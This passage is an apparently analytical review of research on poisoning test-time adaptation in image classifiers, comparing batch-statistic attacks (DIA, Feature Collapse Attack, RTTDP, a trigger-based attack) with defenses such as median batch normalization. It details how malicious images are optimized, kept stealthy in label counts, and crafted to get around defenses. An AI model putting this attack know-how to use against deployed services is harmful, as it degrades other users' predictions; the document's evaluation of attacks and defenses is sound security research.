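The absolute increases are small compared with DIA's original results. Wu and colleagues raised TeBN's error on ImageNet-C by 31 points with 20 malicious images, whereas 40 images raised it by less than 8 points here, with either DIA or FCA. The most likely reason is the pixel limit, which Wu and colleagues did not impose in their main experiments, though the source networks also differ.

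Most of FCA's effect comes from its feature-scattering loss. In tests of each loss separately, again on CIFAR-10-C with TeBN, the scattering loss alone raised the error from 20.0% to 34.3%, about as high as DIA with true labels. The nearest-centroid loss alone raised it to 21.2%, the feature-collapse loss alone to 23.2%, and all three together to 38.9%. The scattering loss uses no class means. It moves every benign image's features as far as possible from where they were, which raises the error because most predictions were right to begin with. The attack would therefore still have most of its effect without the neural-collapse theory behind its other parts.

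The attack gets stronger as the attacker's share of the batch grows. Ten malicious images raised TeBN's error on CIFAR-10-C to 25.1%, 20 raised it to 31.2% and 80 raised it to 49.8%. On MobileNet-v2, a smaller network, the CIFAR increases were similar, but the error on ImageNet-C rose by 17 points instead of 7. Training the source model with AugMix lowered the error under attack on CIFAR-10-C to 24.3%, which is still about nine points above the 15.4% error without an attack.

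These are white-box results. Rifat and colleagues also ran a grey-box variant, in which the attacker sees the batch but has only the source weights and the architecture. FCA then reached 36.0% on TeBN instead of 38.9%, and 36.0% on Tent instead of 38.0%, which they summarize as a loss of about two points. But TeBN never changes its weights, so the attacker has the same information in both tests, and something else must differ between the two sets of runs. A gap of two or three points is therefore too small to show how much stale weights weaken the attack.

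### Robust in one paper, vulnerable in the other

Su and colleagues conclude that TTA methods are "more robust than previously believed", while Rifat and colleagues stress how vulnerable they are. The difference is partly one of emphasis. Su and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on the reruns of older attacks and on CoTTA and ROID, but their experiments also include an attack that ruins Tent. Rifat and colleagues also found that TTA looked considerably more robust when DIA had no access to labels, and changed their verdict only after designing FCA.

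The rest comes from the experiments, which differ in almost every respect.

| | RTTDP | Feature Collapse Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights known to the attacker | Initial | Current (initial in a variant) |
| Other users' inputs | Hidden | Visible |
| True labels | Known for the attacker's own images | None |
| Malicious share | 50% (also 10% and 20%) | 20% (also 5%, 10% and 40%) |
| Largest pixel change | 77/255 | 8/255 |
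| Malicious and benign images | Apparently in separate batches | In the same batch |
| Main route | Updated weights | Batch statistics |

The last two rows matter most. When the attacker's inputs and other users' inputs are in separate batches, the attacker can harm those users only through updated weights, so the damage depends on how freely the method changes the weights. Tent, which changes them in response to every input, loses 54 points, while CoTTA, which averages and restores them, loses about two. In a shared batch, the damage hardly depends on weight updates. TeBN, which an RTTDP attacker couldn't harm from another batch, loses 19 points.

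Rifat and colleagues attacked five methods, but not CoTTA or ROID. These two methods' resistance under RTTDP therefore doesn't show that they would survive an attack from inside the batch, where most TTA methods recompute their statistics. Likewise, FCA's modest effect on Tent doesn't show that Tent would resist RTTDP. FCA's effect is smaller than NHE's because FCA was tested under a tight pixel limit and scored only on the batch being attacked, not on the benign batches that follow.

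Missing labels are a problem only for an attacker who optimizes against other people's images. The RTTDP attacker optimizes against images they chose themselves, so they already know the labels.

Neither paper tests an attacker who shares a batch with the victims but has neither the current weights nor the victims' images. The grey-box variant of FCA still lets the attacker see the whole batch, and Wu and colleagues hid the benign images but let the attacker use the current weights. The untested attacker is the closest of the three to a malicious customer of a service that mixes strangers' inputs in one batch.

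## Attacks that misclassify only inputs carrying a trigger

Nguyen and Nguyen study an attacker who shares a batch with the victims but knows only the initial weights and can't see anyone else's images. This attacker also aims more narrowly, to make the model mislabel only images that carry a trigger. The labels of all other images should look normal to an operator who has no true labels to check them against.

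### Why an attack on a whole class shows in the label counts

Suppose a service processes 200 images per batch, 20 from each of ten classes, and an attacker makes it label every dog as a cat. The operator can't measure the error rate but can count the labels the service returns. In the attacked batch, cat labels rise from 20 to 40 and dog labels fall from 20 to zero. The KL divergence of the new label frequencies from the usual ones is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.14.

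Real attacks are less tidy but leave the same kind of trace. Shared statistics and weights affect similar images in similar ways, so pushing some images toward a label also pushes others like them toward it. The trace is fainter when the attacked class is rarer. With 1,000 equally frequent classes, moving one whole class to another label gives a divergence of only 0.0014, which is easy to miss.

Wu and colleagues aimed the targeted version of their Distribution Invading Attack at a single image and added a stealthy objective to protect the others, though this requires the attacker to see the whole batch and know the true labels. Nguyen and Nguyen's description of all earlier targeted attacks as class-wise therefore doesn't fit this one.

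### Who puts the trigger on the victim's image

Unlike the attacks in the previous sections, which left the victim's image unchanged, these attacks need the trigger to be in the image before it reaches the service. Nguyen and Nguyen allow two ways to add it. Someone can place a physical pattern in the scene, such as a patch on an object that a camera will photograph, or insert the pattern into the file before the victim submits it. In both cases the attacker chooses the pattern but never sees the resulting image.

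One problem with the digital version is that an attacker who can edit the victim's file and knows the source model could add an ordinary evasion perturbation and skip the rest of the attack. If they can't see the image, they may not be able to tailor the perturbation to it, but they could still use a single patch optimized in advance to work on many images. Nguyen and Nguyen don't compare their attack with such a patch.

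The physical version makes more sense, since a person could wear a pattern that makes someone else's camera system mislabel them while an accomplice sends malicious images to the same service. But the experiments don't resemble this case much. One trigger is a patch in the four corners of the image, sized at 15% of it, and the other, SIG, is a faint wave pattern across the whole image. A sticker on a jacket would appear at different positions, sizes and angles, and it would not produce a wave across the frame.

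The threat model's other assumptions are less demanding. The attacker is an ordinary customer who may submit any number of images, with each pixel changed by at most 16/255. They do not know the adaptation method or its settings. They also do not use the service's answers, unlike the attacker that Su and colleagues describe, so they can prepare everything offline. They need the target label but no true labels.

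In the main experiments, the attacker controls 100 of the 200 images in each batch. Nine of the other 100 carry the trigger, about 5% of the batch.

### Training the malicious images on simulated batches

The attacker has to prepare for images they can't see, so they practice on images of their own. They give each one its own perturbation, initially zero, and repeat the following steps 500 times.

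1. Split the images at random into stand-in victims (5–20% of the batch), malicious images (40–60%) and stand-in benign images (the rest).
2. Add the trigger to the victims and the current perturbations to the malicious images.
3. Run the whole batch through the source model, with BN statistics computed on that batch.
4. Compute an attack loss on the victims and a stealth loss on the benign images.
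5. Change the perturbations a little to improve the losses, and clip them to the 16/255 limit.

Since the roles change at random, each perturbation has to work in many different batches. At the end, the attacker adds the perturbations to all their images and submits them.

The attack loss is the cross-entropy between the victims' predictions and the target label. The stealth loss is

KL( p(V, S, B) ‖ p(V̂, Ŝ, B) ), measured on B only.

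Here B denotes the benign images, V and S are the clean victim and malicious images, and V̂ and Ŝ are the same images with the trigger and the perturbations. The source model processes the batch twice, and the loss grows as its predictions for the benign images differ more between the two runs.

This procedure simulates only part of adaptation, though Nguyen and Nguyen call it meta-learning and say that it simulates adaptation. Both losses use the initial weights because the loop never updates them, so the optimization makes the malicious images work through the batch statistics. The paper's appendix gives the same explanation.

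They don't examine what happens inside the network, but a toy channel shows how a shift that applies to every image can single out the triggered ones. Suppose the channel's activation is 2 on images with the trigger and follows a standard normal distribution on the others. If the malicious images move the mean used for normalization from 0 to 1 and leave the variance unchanged, the triggered images keep an activation of 1, while the ReLU sets 84% of the others to zero, so the channel becomes a fairly good trigger detector. If its output favors the target label, the shift helps the attacker on the triggered images and mostly removes the channel's influence on the rest.

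### When success and stealth pull in opposite directions

The gradients of the two losses had a negative cosine similarity in 99.9% of the optimization steps, so a change that lowered one loss nearly always raised the other. This is unsurprising because the attacker gains by distorting the statistics, which are also used to process the benign images. The stealth loss is lowest when the attacker's images have no effect.

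Nguyen and Nguyen argue that attack success should take priority over stealth, because a failed attack is worthless however well hidden. Adding the two losses together would treat them as equally important. Their method instead starts from the gradient of the attack loss, a, and the gradient of the stealth loss, c, and looks for an update direction d whose distance from a is at most half the length of a. Inside that region it chooses the d that makes the most progress on the least favorable mixture of a and c. The region is narrower than a round one by a factor of √(1 + λ) along the line from a toward c, where λ = κ(1 − s), s is the cosine similarity between the gradients, and κ is a constant. For example, if s is −0.5 and κ is 10, λ is 15, and d can move only a quarter as far toward the stealth gradient as it could in a round region.

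Because d differs from a by at most half of a's length, the two point in broadly the same direction, and a small enough step lowers the attack loss. Nguyen and Nguyen prove this for a smooth loss. The guarantee applies to the attacker's simulated batch on the source model and does not cover stealth.

### Results on five undefended methods

Nguyen and Nguyen attacked Tent, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO (a later method based on entropy), using ResNet-32 for the CIFAR benchmarks and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. ASR is the share of triggered images that the model classified as the target label. Each range spans the five methods, and all figures are percentages.

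| Benchmark | Trigger | ASR, no attack | ASR, attacked | Benign accuracy, no attack | Benign accuracy, attacked | Accuracy without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Wave | 2.9–3.1 | 89.6–95.9 | 72.0–74.5 | 35.6–42.9 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Patch | 2.8–3.6 | 79.3–93.3 | 72.3–74.7 | 38.7–50.7 | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Wave | about 0.1 | 66.9–81.5 | 44.1–45.6 | 23.9–27.1 | 11.1 |
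| CIFAR-100-C | Patch | 0.8–1.0 | 88.0–93.5 | 44.5–45.8 | 21.6–24.7 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet-C | Wave | 0–0.1 | 95.2–97.0 | 48.7–50.9 | 30.3–34.5 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet-C | Patch | about 0.1 | 88.5–92.5 | 48.7–50.9 | 20.1–25.0 | 37.5 |

SAR was the easiest method to attack on both CIFAR benchmarks, although it had been more robust than Tent, RPL or EATA when Su and colleagues attacked them. This is consistent with the attack working through batch statistics, which SAR recomputes as the other methods do.

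On CIFAR-10-C, replacing ResNet-32 with ResNet-50 lowered the ASR to 41–76% for the wave trigger and 37–73% for the patch trigger. Corruption severity had less effect, as the wave trigger's ASR against Tent on CIFAR-10-C was 87% at severity 1 and 91% at severity 5.

Nguyen and Nguyen also tested the objectives of the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA) and Realistic Test-Time Data Poisoning (RTTDP) under the same threat model. The original objectives ignore the trigger, and their ASR was below 10% in every setting. With the simulated batches described above, FCA reached 50–63% on CIFAR-10-C and 87–96% on ImageNet-C with the wave trigger, the latter close to the new attack's 95–97%. So on ImageNet-C, most of the success comes from simulating batches with triggered images, and the new way of combining gradients adds little.

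### The cost to everyone else

Benign accuracy fell by 24 to 36 points on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the method and trigger, whereas an attack that misclassified only triggered images would have left it unchanged. On ImageNet-C, every attacked method did worse on benign images than the unadapted source model. Wu and colleagues kept the drop to about two points with their stealthy objective, but their attacker had much better access.

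The label counts nonetheless stayed close to normal. On CIFAR-10-C, the KL divergence from the label distribution without an attack was about 0.006 for the new attack and over 0.03 for FCA, whose predictions were also concentrated on particular labels. Label counts can stay normal despite many errors because some errors cancel out. For example, if there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the model labels a third of the cats as dogs and a third of the dogs as cats, the totals don't change.

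Nguyen and Nguyen defend this measure of stealth by arguing that operators have no true labels and might mistake the loss of accuracy for an unusually difficult batch, though they concede that the loss could in theory reveal the attack. The phrase "only inputs carrying a trigger" fairly describes which images receive the attacker's chosen label, but the attack also causes some images without a trigger to be misclassified.

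The ablation shows how the two aims trade against each other. These figures, in percent, are for Tent on CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger.

| How the attacker combines the losses | ASR | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.9 | 74.3 |
| Attack loss only | 99.3 | 32.2 |
| Plain sum of both losses | 50.0 | 64.1 |
| PCGrad | 36.4 | 61.9 |
| CAGrad | 50.9 | 59.7 |
| Round region around the attack gradient | 82.5 | 49.7 |
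| Narrowed region (the proposed method) | 89.6 | 42.9 |

PCGrad and CAGrad, general methods for training a model on several conflicting objectives, treat the objectives as equals and performed no better than the plain sum. Compared with the round region, the narrowed one raised ASR by seven points and lowered benign accuracy by seven points, with a similar label divergence. This looks like a different point on the same trade-off between ASR and benign accuracy. An attacker might reach it by giving the attack loss more weight in the sum, but the ablation doesn't include that comparison. On ImageNet-C the region hardly narrows, because κ is set to 0.01 there, which shrinks it by no more than 1%.

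### How much of the batch the attacker needs

The ASR falls quickly as the attacker's share of the batch shrinks. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, the ASR against Tent was 89.6% when the attacker supplied half of the batch, 60.9% at 40%, 34.2% at 30% and 14.5% at 20%. The other four methods followed the same pattern, and none had an ASR above 17.4% at the lowest share. Part of the drop may come from the rehearsal, since the simulated batches were 40–60% malicious and may have left the images poorly suited to smaller shares.

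Benign accuracy recovers as the share falls. At a 30% share, it was 72.1%, about two points below normal, and a third of the triggered images still got the target label. An attacker who can try several times, or who needs only one success, might prefer that share to the 50% used in the headline results. Smaller perturbations have a similar effect. Halving the limit to 8/255 reduced the ASR against Tent to 73.1% and raised benign accuracy to 59.2%, and at 4/255 the figures were 55.6% and 65.3%.

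The number of triggered images also matters, and here the experiments favor the attack. Nguyen and Nguyen varied the triggered share of the other users' images from 6% to 15%, so every batch contained at least six triggered images. These images contribute to the batch statistics and may make one another more likely to be misclassified. The experiments don't test rarer triggers, such as a single person walking past a camera with a patch on their coat, who might supply one image in 200.

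### Compared with a backdoor from training

A backdoor attack makes a model assign a chosen label to inputs carrying a trigger, and it normally happens during training. *BadNets*, the earliest example, put a pattern of bright pixels in the corner of images of handwritten digits, according to *AdaptGuard* (2023). In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), the attacker adds samples carrying the trigger to the clean training set, and the model's owner unknowingly trains on the mixture. The resulting weights link the trigger to the label.

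A backdoor's trigger works on any input, in any batch, for as long as the operator uses the backdoored weights. An attacker who submits malicious images to a shared test batch plants nothing in advance. The source model stays clean, so inspecting it before deployment would not reveal the attack, but the attacker has to get malicious images into every batch that contains a victim.

Whether any of the effect outlasts the shared batch is an open question. Tent, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO all keep updated normalization weights, so a batch full of triggered images that the model confidently labels as the target could strengthen the link between trigger and target in later batches. A simple test would be to stop sending malicious images, keep sending triggered ones, and measure how long the ASR stays above 3%, but Nguyen and Nguyen don't report one. Most of the effect probably ends with the batch,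 because they optimize the images against fixed weights and success depends heavily on the attacker's share of the batch. Their term "backdoor-like" accurately describes the trigger, but they haven't shown that the effect persists.

Backdoors also need to be stealthier than attacks on test-time adaptation. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that a backdoored model must behave normally without the trigger, or the owner will notice during testing, so researchers report clean accuracy alongside the attack success rate. An attack on test-time adaptation that lowers benign accuracy by 30 points would be a poor backdoor by this standard, but it can go unnoticed because nobody tests the adapted model on labeled data.

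Backdoor defenses only partly work against these attacks. Some repair a finished model by fine-tuning it or pruning suspicious neurons, but *AdaptGuard* points out that these need clean training data, which operators who adapt models usually lack. They also try to remove a fault that isn't in the source weights. Removing the trigger from incoming images makes more sense. Nguyen and Nguyen tested one such purification defense on CIFAR-10-C with the patch trigger, and it reduced the ASR from 79–93% to 51–66%.

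### What an operator could still notice

The divergence of 0.006 is small but detectable. A standard goodness-of-fit test multiplies the divergence by twice the number of predictions and compares the result with a threshold. With ten classes and one false alarm per thousand tests, the threshold is about 28, and sampling variation alone produces a result of 9 on average. A true divergence of 0.03 would typically cross the threshold after about 300 predictions, and one of 0.006 after about 1,600, or eight batches of 200. The new attack therefore takes about five times as long to detect, but the delay matters less if the attack continues for days.

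That calculation assumes the operator knows the normal label frequencies exactly. Nguyen and Nguyen measured divergence against the same data without an attack, a reference no operator has. In a real stream, the mix of classes changes with the users and the season, so a monitor sensitive enough to detect 0.006 would often raise false alarms.

The published divergence may also make the attack look stealthier than it is. The stated aim covers only images without the trigger, but an operator counts every label. Suppose nine of the 100 images from other users carry the trigger, one from each class other than the target. If the attack succeeds on all nine, the target's count rises from 10 to 19. The divergence over those 100 images is then about 0.037, as large as the one that exposed FCA, even if every other prediction is unchanged. Over the whole batch, with the attacker's own images spread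 evenly over the classes, it is about 0.010. The divergence would be smaller if fewer images carried the trigger, so stealth in this sense depends on the attacker using the trigger sparingly.

The fall in benign accuracy is a much stronger signal, and an operator could measure it by adding a few of their own labeled images to each batch. Ten per batch would give 100 labeled images after ten batches. Tent on CIFAR-10-C would normally classify about 74 of them correctly, give or take four or five, but only about 43 under this attack. The added images would have to resemble the current inputs, which takes some effort if conditions keep changing. An operator could also run a sample of images again in a different batch and check whether their predicted labels change. A triggered image should lose its target label if the new batch contains no malicious images. Nguyen and Nguyen list consistency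 checks and monitors of drift over time among the defenses they have not evaluated, and an attacker who knew about either might adapt to it.

An operator could spot the traffic without any of these monitors. To supply half of every batch, the attacker has to send as many images as all the other users combined, and Nguyen and Nguyen suggest flooding the service to raise the odds of sharing a batch with a victim. They acknowledge that sharing a batch may take good timing or some influence over scheduling, and they have not tested the attack on a service that queues or shuffles its requests.

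## Defenses that estimate batch statistics robustly

An operator who can't keep malicious images out of a shared batch can still limit how far they shift its statistics. The mean doesn't provide this limit, because a malicious value's effect on it grows in proportion to the value's size. In the earlier batch of 200 activations, 190 benign ones follow a standard normal distribution and ten malicious ones equal 10, so the mean is about 0.5. If the attacker raises the ten values to 1,000, the mean rises to about 50. A single value of 10,000 would have the same effect.

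The median is the middle of the 200 sorted values, so it depends on how many values lie on each side of it and not on how far away they are. With ten malicious values at the top, the lower half of the batch consists of 100 of the 190 benign values. The median is therefore the point with 52.6% of the benign distribution below it, which is about 0.07, whether the malicious values equal 10 or 1,000. It rises to 0.32 with 40 malicious values and 0.97 with 80. Once half of the values are malicious, the attacker can put the median anywhere.

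### Diluting the mean

Wu and colleagues proposed keeping the mean but mixing it with statistics that an attacker on the test batch can't change. Each BN layer uses

μ̄ = τμₛ + (1 − τ)μₜ and σ̄² = τσₛ² + (1 − τ)σₜ²,

where the subscript s marks the training-time statistics, t marks those of the test batch, and τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 the layer uses only the test batch, as TeBN does, and at τ = 1 it uses only the training-time values. (The preprint's description of the experiment gives these two ends the other way round, but its results fit the formula, since both accuracy and ASR fall as τ rises.)

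Mixing multiplies the attacker's effect on the mean by 1 − τ. With τ = 0.6, ten malicious values of 10 move the mean by 0.2 instead of 0.5, but ten values of 25 move it by 0.5 again. Mixing makes the attack harder but puts no upper limit on its effect. An attacker who can't produce larger activations can add more malicious images instead.

Relying on training-time statistics lowers accuracy, because they describe clear photographs and not foggy ones. On ImageNet-C with 20 malicious images in a batch of 200, accuracy on corrupted images held up until τ, the weight on the training-time statistics, passed 0.6, so Wu and colleagues recommend that value. At that setting, the targeted attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 20%, but only in a network that was also adversarially trained.

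Wu and colleagues also used the training-time statistics alone in the last few BN layers, where the attack shifts the statistics most. Doing this in the last 8 of the 53 layers lowered the ASR on an ordinary network by about 40 points, and extending it to the last 16 lowered accuracy by only about two points. The loss may be small because fog and noise mostly change simple features such as edges and contrast, which the early layers compute, and those layers still adapt. Both measures together lowered the ASR of 20 malicious images on the ordinary network from 100% to about 50%. They concede that an attacker with more images may still succeed with a high probability.

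Rifat and colleagues tested the mixing defense against their Feature Collapse Attack (FCA) on CIFAR-10-C, and it helped very little. TeBN's error under attack was 38.9% with no weight on the training-time statistics, 36.2% at a weight of 0.6 and 34.2% at 0.8, compared with 20.0% without an attack. EATA's error fell from 40.2% to 35.3% at a weight of 0.4 and then stayed there.

These figures somewhat understate the protection. A large weight on the training-time statistics also gives up part of the benefit of adaptation, so some of the remaining error would occur without an attacker. Rifat and colleagues report only the errors under attack at each weight, so readers cannot separate the error caused by the attack from the error caused by weaker adaptation. Their practical objection still holds, since the best weight differs between TTA methods and an operator without labeled data has no obvious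 way to find it.

### Median batch normalization

*MedBN* replaces the mean itself. For each channel, median batch normalization takes the activations z of all images at all positions and computes

η = median of z, and ρ² = mean of (z − η)².

The layer then subtracts η, divides by ρ, and applies the learned γ and β as usual. The model needs no retraining. In a TTA method that recomputes statistics on the test batch, the operator only has to change the formula for those statistics in each BN layer. Tent, for example, still lowers entropy by adjusting γ and β.

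The paper's theorem concerns a set of n numbers, m of which the attacker controls. For any m of at least one, the attacker can move the mean arbitrarily far. If m is less than n/2, the distance between the median of the whole set and the median of the benign values stays finite. Even if the overall median is a malicious value, it lies between the smallest and largest benign values, because the malicious values are too few to fill either half. So its distance from the benign median is at most the range of the benign values.

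This guarantee is limited because a finite shift can still be large. In the example, 80 malicious values out of 200 move the median by nearly a standard deviation. The theorem also treats the benign values as fixed, but in a deep network, the benign activations at one layer depend on the statistics of all earlier layers, so the attacker can move the range that is supposed to confine the median. Each channel also has its own median, which lets the attacker combine modest shifts across thousands of channels. The paper extends the theorem to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activation vectors, but computing it in every layer would take too long.

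The theorem also does not cover the spread. Since ρ² is still a mean, an attacker can make it arbitrarily large with one extreme value. It equals the ordinary variance plus (μ − η)², so it is never smaller than the variance it replaces. In the batch with ten malicious values of 10, ρ is 2.43 and the ordinary standard deviation is 2.39.

The median still prevents most of the damage in that example. Ordinary BN turned a benign activation of 0.3 into −0.08, which the next ReLU set to zero. Median normalization turns it into 0.10, which passes through. The ReLU now wrongly zeroes 2.6% of benign activations, those between 0 and 0.07, instead of 19%. A strong activation of 2 still shrinks to 0.80, but this does less harm than zeroing it because later layers can partly undo the shrinkage.

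### What the median costs and what it prevents

A more thorough version would also use the median for the spread. *MedBN* tested the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of |z − η|, alongside the main method. The table gives results under TeBN in percent. The tests used the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) with no limit on pixel changes, at severity 5, in batches of 200 images with 40 malicious images on the CIFAR benchmarks or 20 on ImageNet-C.

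| Benchmark | Statistics | Error, no attack | Targeted ASR | Benign error, indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary BN | 14.9 | 83.9 | 31.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | MedBN | 15.2 | 19.2 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | MAD | 18.4 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Ordinary BN | 40.1 | 91.8 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | MedBN | 40.8 | 2.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | MAD | 46.1 | 0.1 | 53.4 |
| ImageNet-C | Ordinary BN | 66.6 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
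| ImageNet-C | MedBN | 69.6 | 0.4 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet-C | MAD | 85.1 | 0.3 | 85.0 |

MAD nearly eliminates targeted attacks, but on ImageNet-C the model performs worse with MAD and no attacker than with ordinary BN under attack. A plausible reason is that many channels respond strongly to only a few images. The median deviation then reflects the weak responses to the other images, so the layer divides by too small a number.

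MedBN lowers accuracy by less than a point on the CIFAR benchmarks and by about three points on ImageNet-C, more than the "negligible" loss the paper describes. Its benefit under attack is much larger. On ImageNet-C, the indiscriminate attack added only 0.2 points to the error. Protection is weaker on CIFAR-10-C, where nearly a fifth of the targeted attacks succeeded and the indiscriminate attack added seven points to the error.

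MedBN also protects less as the attacker's share grows, as expected from how a median is computed. On CIFAR-10-C, the targeted ASR under MedBN was 7.1% with ten malicious images, 19.2% with 40 and 38.3% with 80. With 80, the indiscriminate attack raised the error on benign images to 34.2%, compared with 50.5% under ordinary BN.

*MedBN* also says the attack is more difficult on smaller batches with the same malicious share, but its results don't show this. With ordinary BN, the targeted ASR on CIFAR-10-C was 83.9% at a batch size of 200 and 84.6% at 16. With MedBN, it rose from 19.2% to 29.1% as the batch size fell from 200 to 16, and on CIFAR-100-C it rose from 2.8% to 12.7%. Operators who use MedBN should therefore avoid very small batches.

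One experiment tested MedBN on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel rather than the whole image. Each batch contained three street scenes, one of them malicious. Attacks that tried to change the label of a single pixel succeeded 69% of the time with ordinary BN and never with MedBN. Without an attack, MedBN slightly lowered the usual accuracy measure for this task, the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, from 25.4% to 24.2%.

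### Combining the median with other methods

The next table shows how MedBN changed the results of methods that adapt in other ways. Each cell gives the percentage under ordinary BN, then under MedBN. sEMA keeps a running average of the BN statistics, starting from the training-time values, and mDIA is *MedBN*'s implementation of the mixing defense by Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Targeted ASR, CIFAR-10-C | Targeted ASR, ImageNet-C | Benign error, CIFAR-10-C | Benign error, ImageNet-C |
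|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 72.4 → 18.4 | 91.5 → 0.4 | 28.1 → 20.3 | 72.8 → 68.0 |
| SoTTA | 21.5 → 7.8 | 15.3 → 0.8 | 20.4 → 16.5 | 66.1 → 64.2 |
| sEMA | 18.2 → 8.7 | 11.0 → 0.3 | 21.7 → 17.8 | 73.2 → 70.2 |
| mDIA | 33.9 → 8.8 | 32.2 → 1.1 | 28.0 → 19.1 | 77.3 → 69.2 |

SoTTA, sEMA and mDIA all use some statistics from outside the current batch, and even with ordinary BN they resist the targeted attack far better than Tent. On CIFAR-10-C, sEMA without the median has about the same ASR (18.2%) as TeBN with it (19.2%). Averaging reduces the weight of the current batch, while the median reduces the weight of extreme values within it. Using both gave better results than either alone.

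The results for sEMA depend on when the attack happens. Its running average gives the current batch a weight of 20% and the previous average 80%. In these tests the model had adapted only to benign batches before the attacked one, which favors a defense that averages over past batches. If an attacker applies the same shift to the mean of every batch, the running average contains 67% of that shift after five batches and 89% after ten.

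*MedBN* also reports tests with malicious images in every batch. The targeted ASR against sEMA with ordinary BN was 16.1%, no higher than before, plausibly because each batch had a new victim and target label, so the earlier shifts pointed in unrelated directions. An indiscriminate attack has the same aim in every batch, and under this attack sEMA's benign error rose from 21.7% to 28.8%. But TeBN's error also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%, although TeBN carries nothing from one batch to the next. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must therefore have contributed, so only part of sEMA's increase can come from accumulated shifts.

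### Attackers who know about the median

In *MedBN*'s main tests, the attacker knows the weights, the batch, the labels and the defense, and uses the median statistics when searching for malicious pixels. The paper also tests two variants of this attacker against Tent. The first has only the initial weights, and its targeted attack success rate was 53.7% under ordinary BN and 11.2% under MedBN. The second, called "adaptive", adds a penalty that keeps the median of the malicious activations close to the median of the benign ones. Its success rate was 31.9% under ordinary BN and 7.5% under MedBN.

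The adaptive result is weak evidence for the defense. The extra penalty, which keeps the malicious median near the benign one, more than halved the attack's success even against ordinary BN, so it mainly restrained the attacker. It also has little to do with the gradient, which is what makes the median hard to attack.

Under ordinary BN, the effect of a malicious activation x on a victim's normalized activation â is −(1 + â·x̂)/(nσ), where the 1 comes from the mean. A tiny change to an activation that isn't itself the median leaves the median where it was, so the derivative of the median with respect to that activation is zero. The 1 disappears, and what remains is

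∂â/∂x = −â·x̂/(nρ),

which comes entirely from the spread. For a victim's activation near the center of the channel, â is close to zero, and the attacker's search receives almost no signal about how to move it.

Nguyen and Nguyen call this gradient masking, which means that a defense hides the direction in which the attacker should move without removing the vulnerability. The median still responds to malicious activations, since it jumps to a neighboring value whenever one of them crosses it. But gradient descent misses these jumps because it follows the slope at the current point, and that slope is zero. An attacker who can find a useful direction another way doesn't need that gradient.

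### Images crafted on ordinary BN

The simplest other way to attack MedBN is to ignore it when crafting the malicious images. Rifat and colleagues used FCA to craft images on a model with ordinary BN layers, then submitted them to models that used MedBN. On CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images out of 200 and each pixel changed by at most 8/255, MedBN was largely ineffective for all five TTA methods they tested. They report this result only in a bar chart. They argue that MedBN makes malicious images harder to generate but doesn't make the model much more robust.

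Nguyen and Nguyen assume the attacker doesn't know which defense the service uses, so they craft the malicious images against ordinary batch normalization (BN). Their trigger attack still reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 80% against MedBN. They explain that shifts in BN's statistics can carry over to MedBN's median-based statistics.

For example, if 40 of the 200 activations are malicious and each equals 1 instead of 10, the mean moves to 0.2 and the median to 0.32. The median would move just as far if the malicious values were 10 or 1,000, because it matters only that they lie above it. So the median protects against a few extreme values, but it can move further than the mean when many malicious values are shifted modestly in one direction. A search through ordinary BN that raises the mean of a channel will often produce such a shift, and so raise the median too. Any increase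 in the spread also carries over, because MedBN still computes the spread as a mean.

A tight limit on pixel changes may favor the attacker when the defense uses the median. *MedBN* found that a limit of 8/255 reduced the disturbance of the statistics in the early layers, and the median has the least advantage over the mean when the malicious values are less extreme. In *MedBN*'s own tests under that limit, the targeted ASR was 58.0% with ordinary BN and 16.1% with the median. This gap may overstate the defense's strength, because the attacker optimized its inputs through the median and the missing gradient may have weakened the attack.

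It is still unclear how much of the protection comes from gradient masking. FCA is designed to degrade predictions on every benign image, while *MedBN*'s figure under the 8/255 limit is for a targeted attack, so the two results are not directly comparable. A cleaner test would attack one defended model twice with the same objective, optimizing the malicious inputs once through the median and once through the mean. A stronger attack might compute predictions with the median but choose each step using the gradient of the mean, a common way around masked gradients in evasion research.

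The 80% figure is weak evidence about how MedBN performs under the conditions it was designed for, assuming the test used the same share of malicious images as Nguyen and Nguyen's main experiments. In those experiments the attacker supplies 100 of the 200 images, but the theorem behind MedBN requires fewer than half of the values to be malicious. *MedBN* defines the median as the smallest value with at least half of the batch below it, so if the 100 malicious activations all lie above the benign ones, the median is itself malicious and the attacker can set it freely. FCA's result is more serious because it needed only a fifth of the batch.

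### Normalization that ignores the batch

Normalizing each image independently of the rest of the batch completely prevents malicious images from affecting others through shared statistics, which no estimate of batch statistics, including the median, can do. One way to do this is to freeze the statistics at their training-time values, which is the same as setting τ = 1 in the mixing formula. Another is group normalization, which divides a layer's channels into groups and normalizes each group within a single image. Layer normalization does the same with all channels in one group.

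Frozen statistics are the easiest defense to adopt because they require no retraining, but they give up the accuracy that TeBN gains. In tests by Wu and colleagues, TeBN gained about 12 points at severity 3 on ImageNet-C, much less than the 31 points that their indiscriminate attack added to its error with 20 malicious images. At severity 5, every method that Su and colleagues attacked on ImageNet-C still had a lower error than the unadapted model, so going back to that model and its frozen statistics would have raised the error more than any of their attacks did. Whether to freeze the statistics therefore depends on how corrupted the inputs are and how likely an attack is.

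Group and layer normalization can't directly replace BN in a trained network, because its weights were learned for BN's output. The operator has to train or obtain a different source model. A fair measure of the drawbacks would compare two networks that differ only in their normalization layers, but the experiments on attacks contain no such comparison.

None of these layers protects a model that keeps updating its weights, as the attacks on TTT in networks with group normalization showed. Even with frozen statistics or group normalization, Tent still updates γ and β based on the incoming images.

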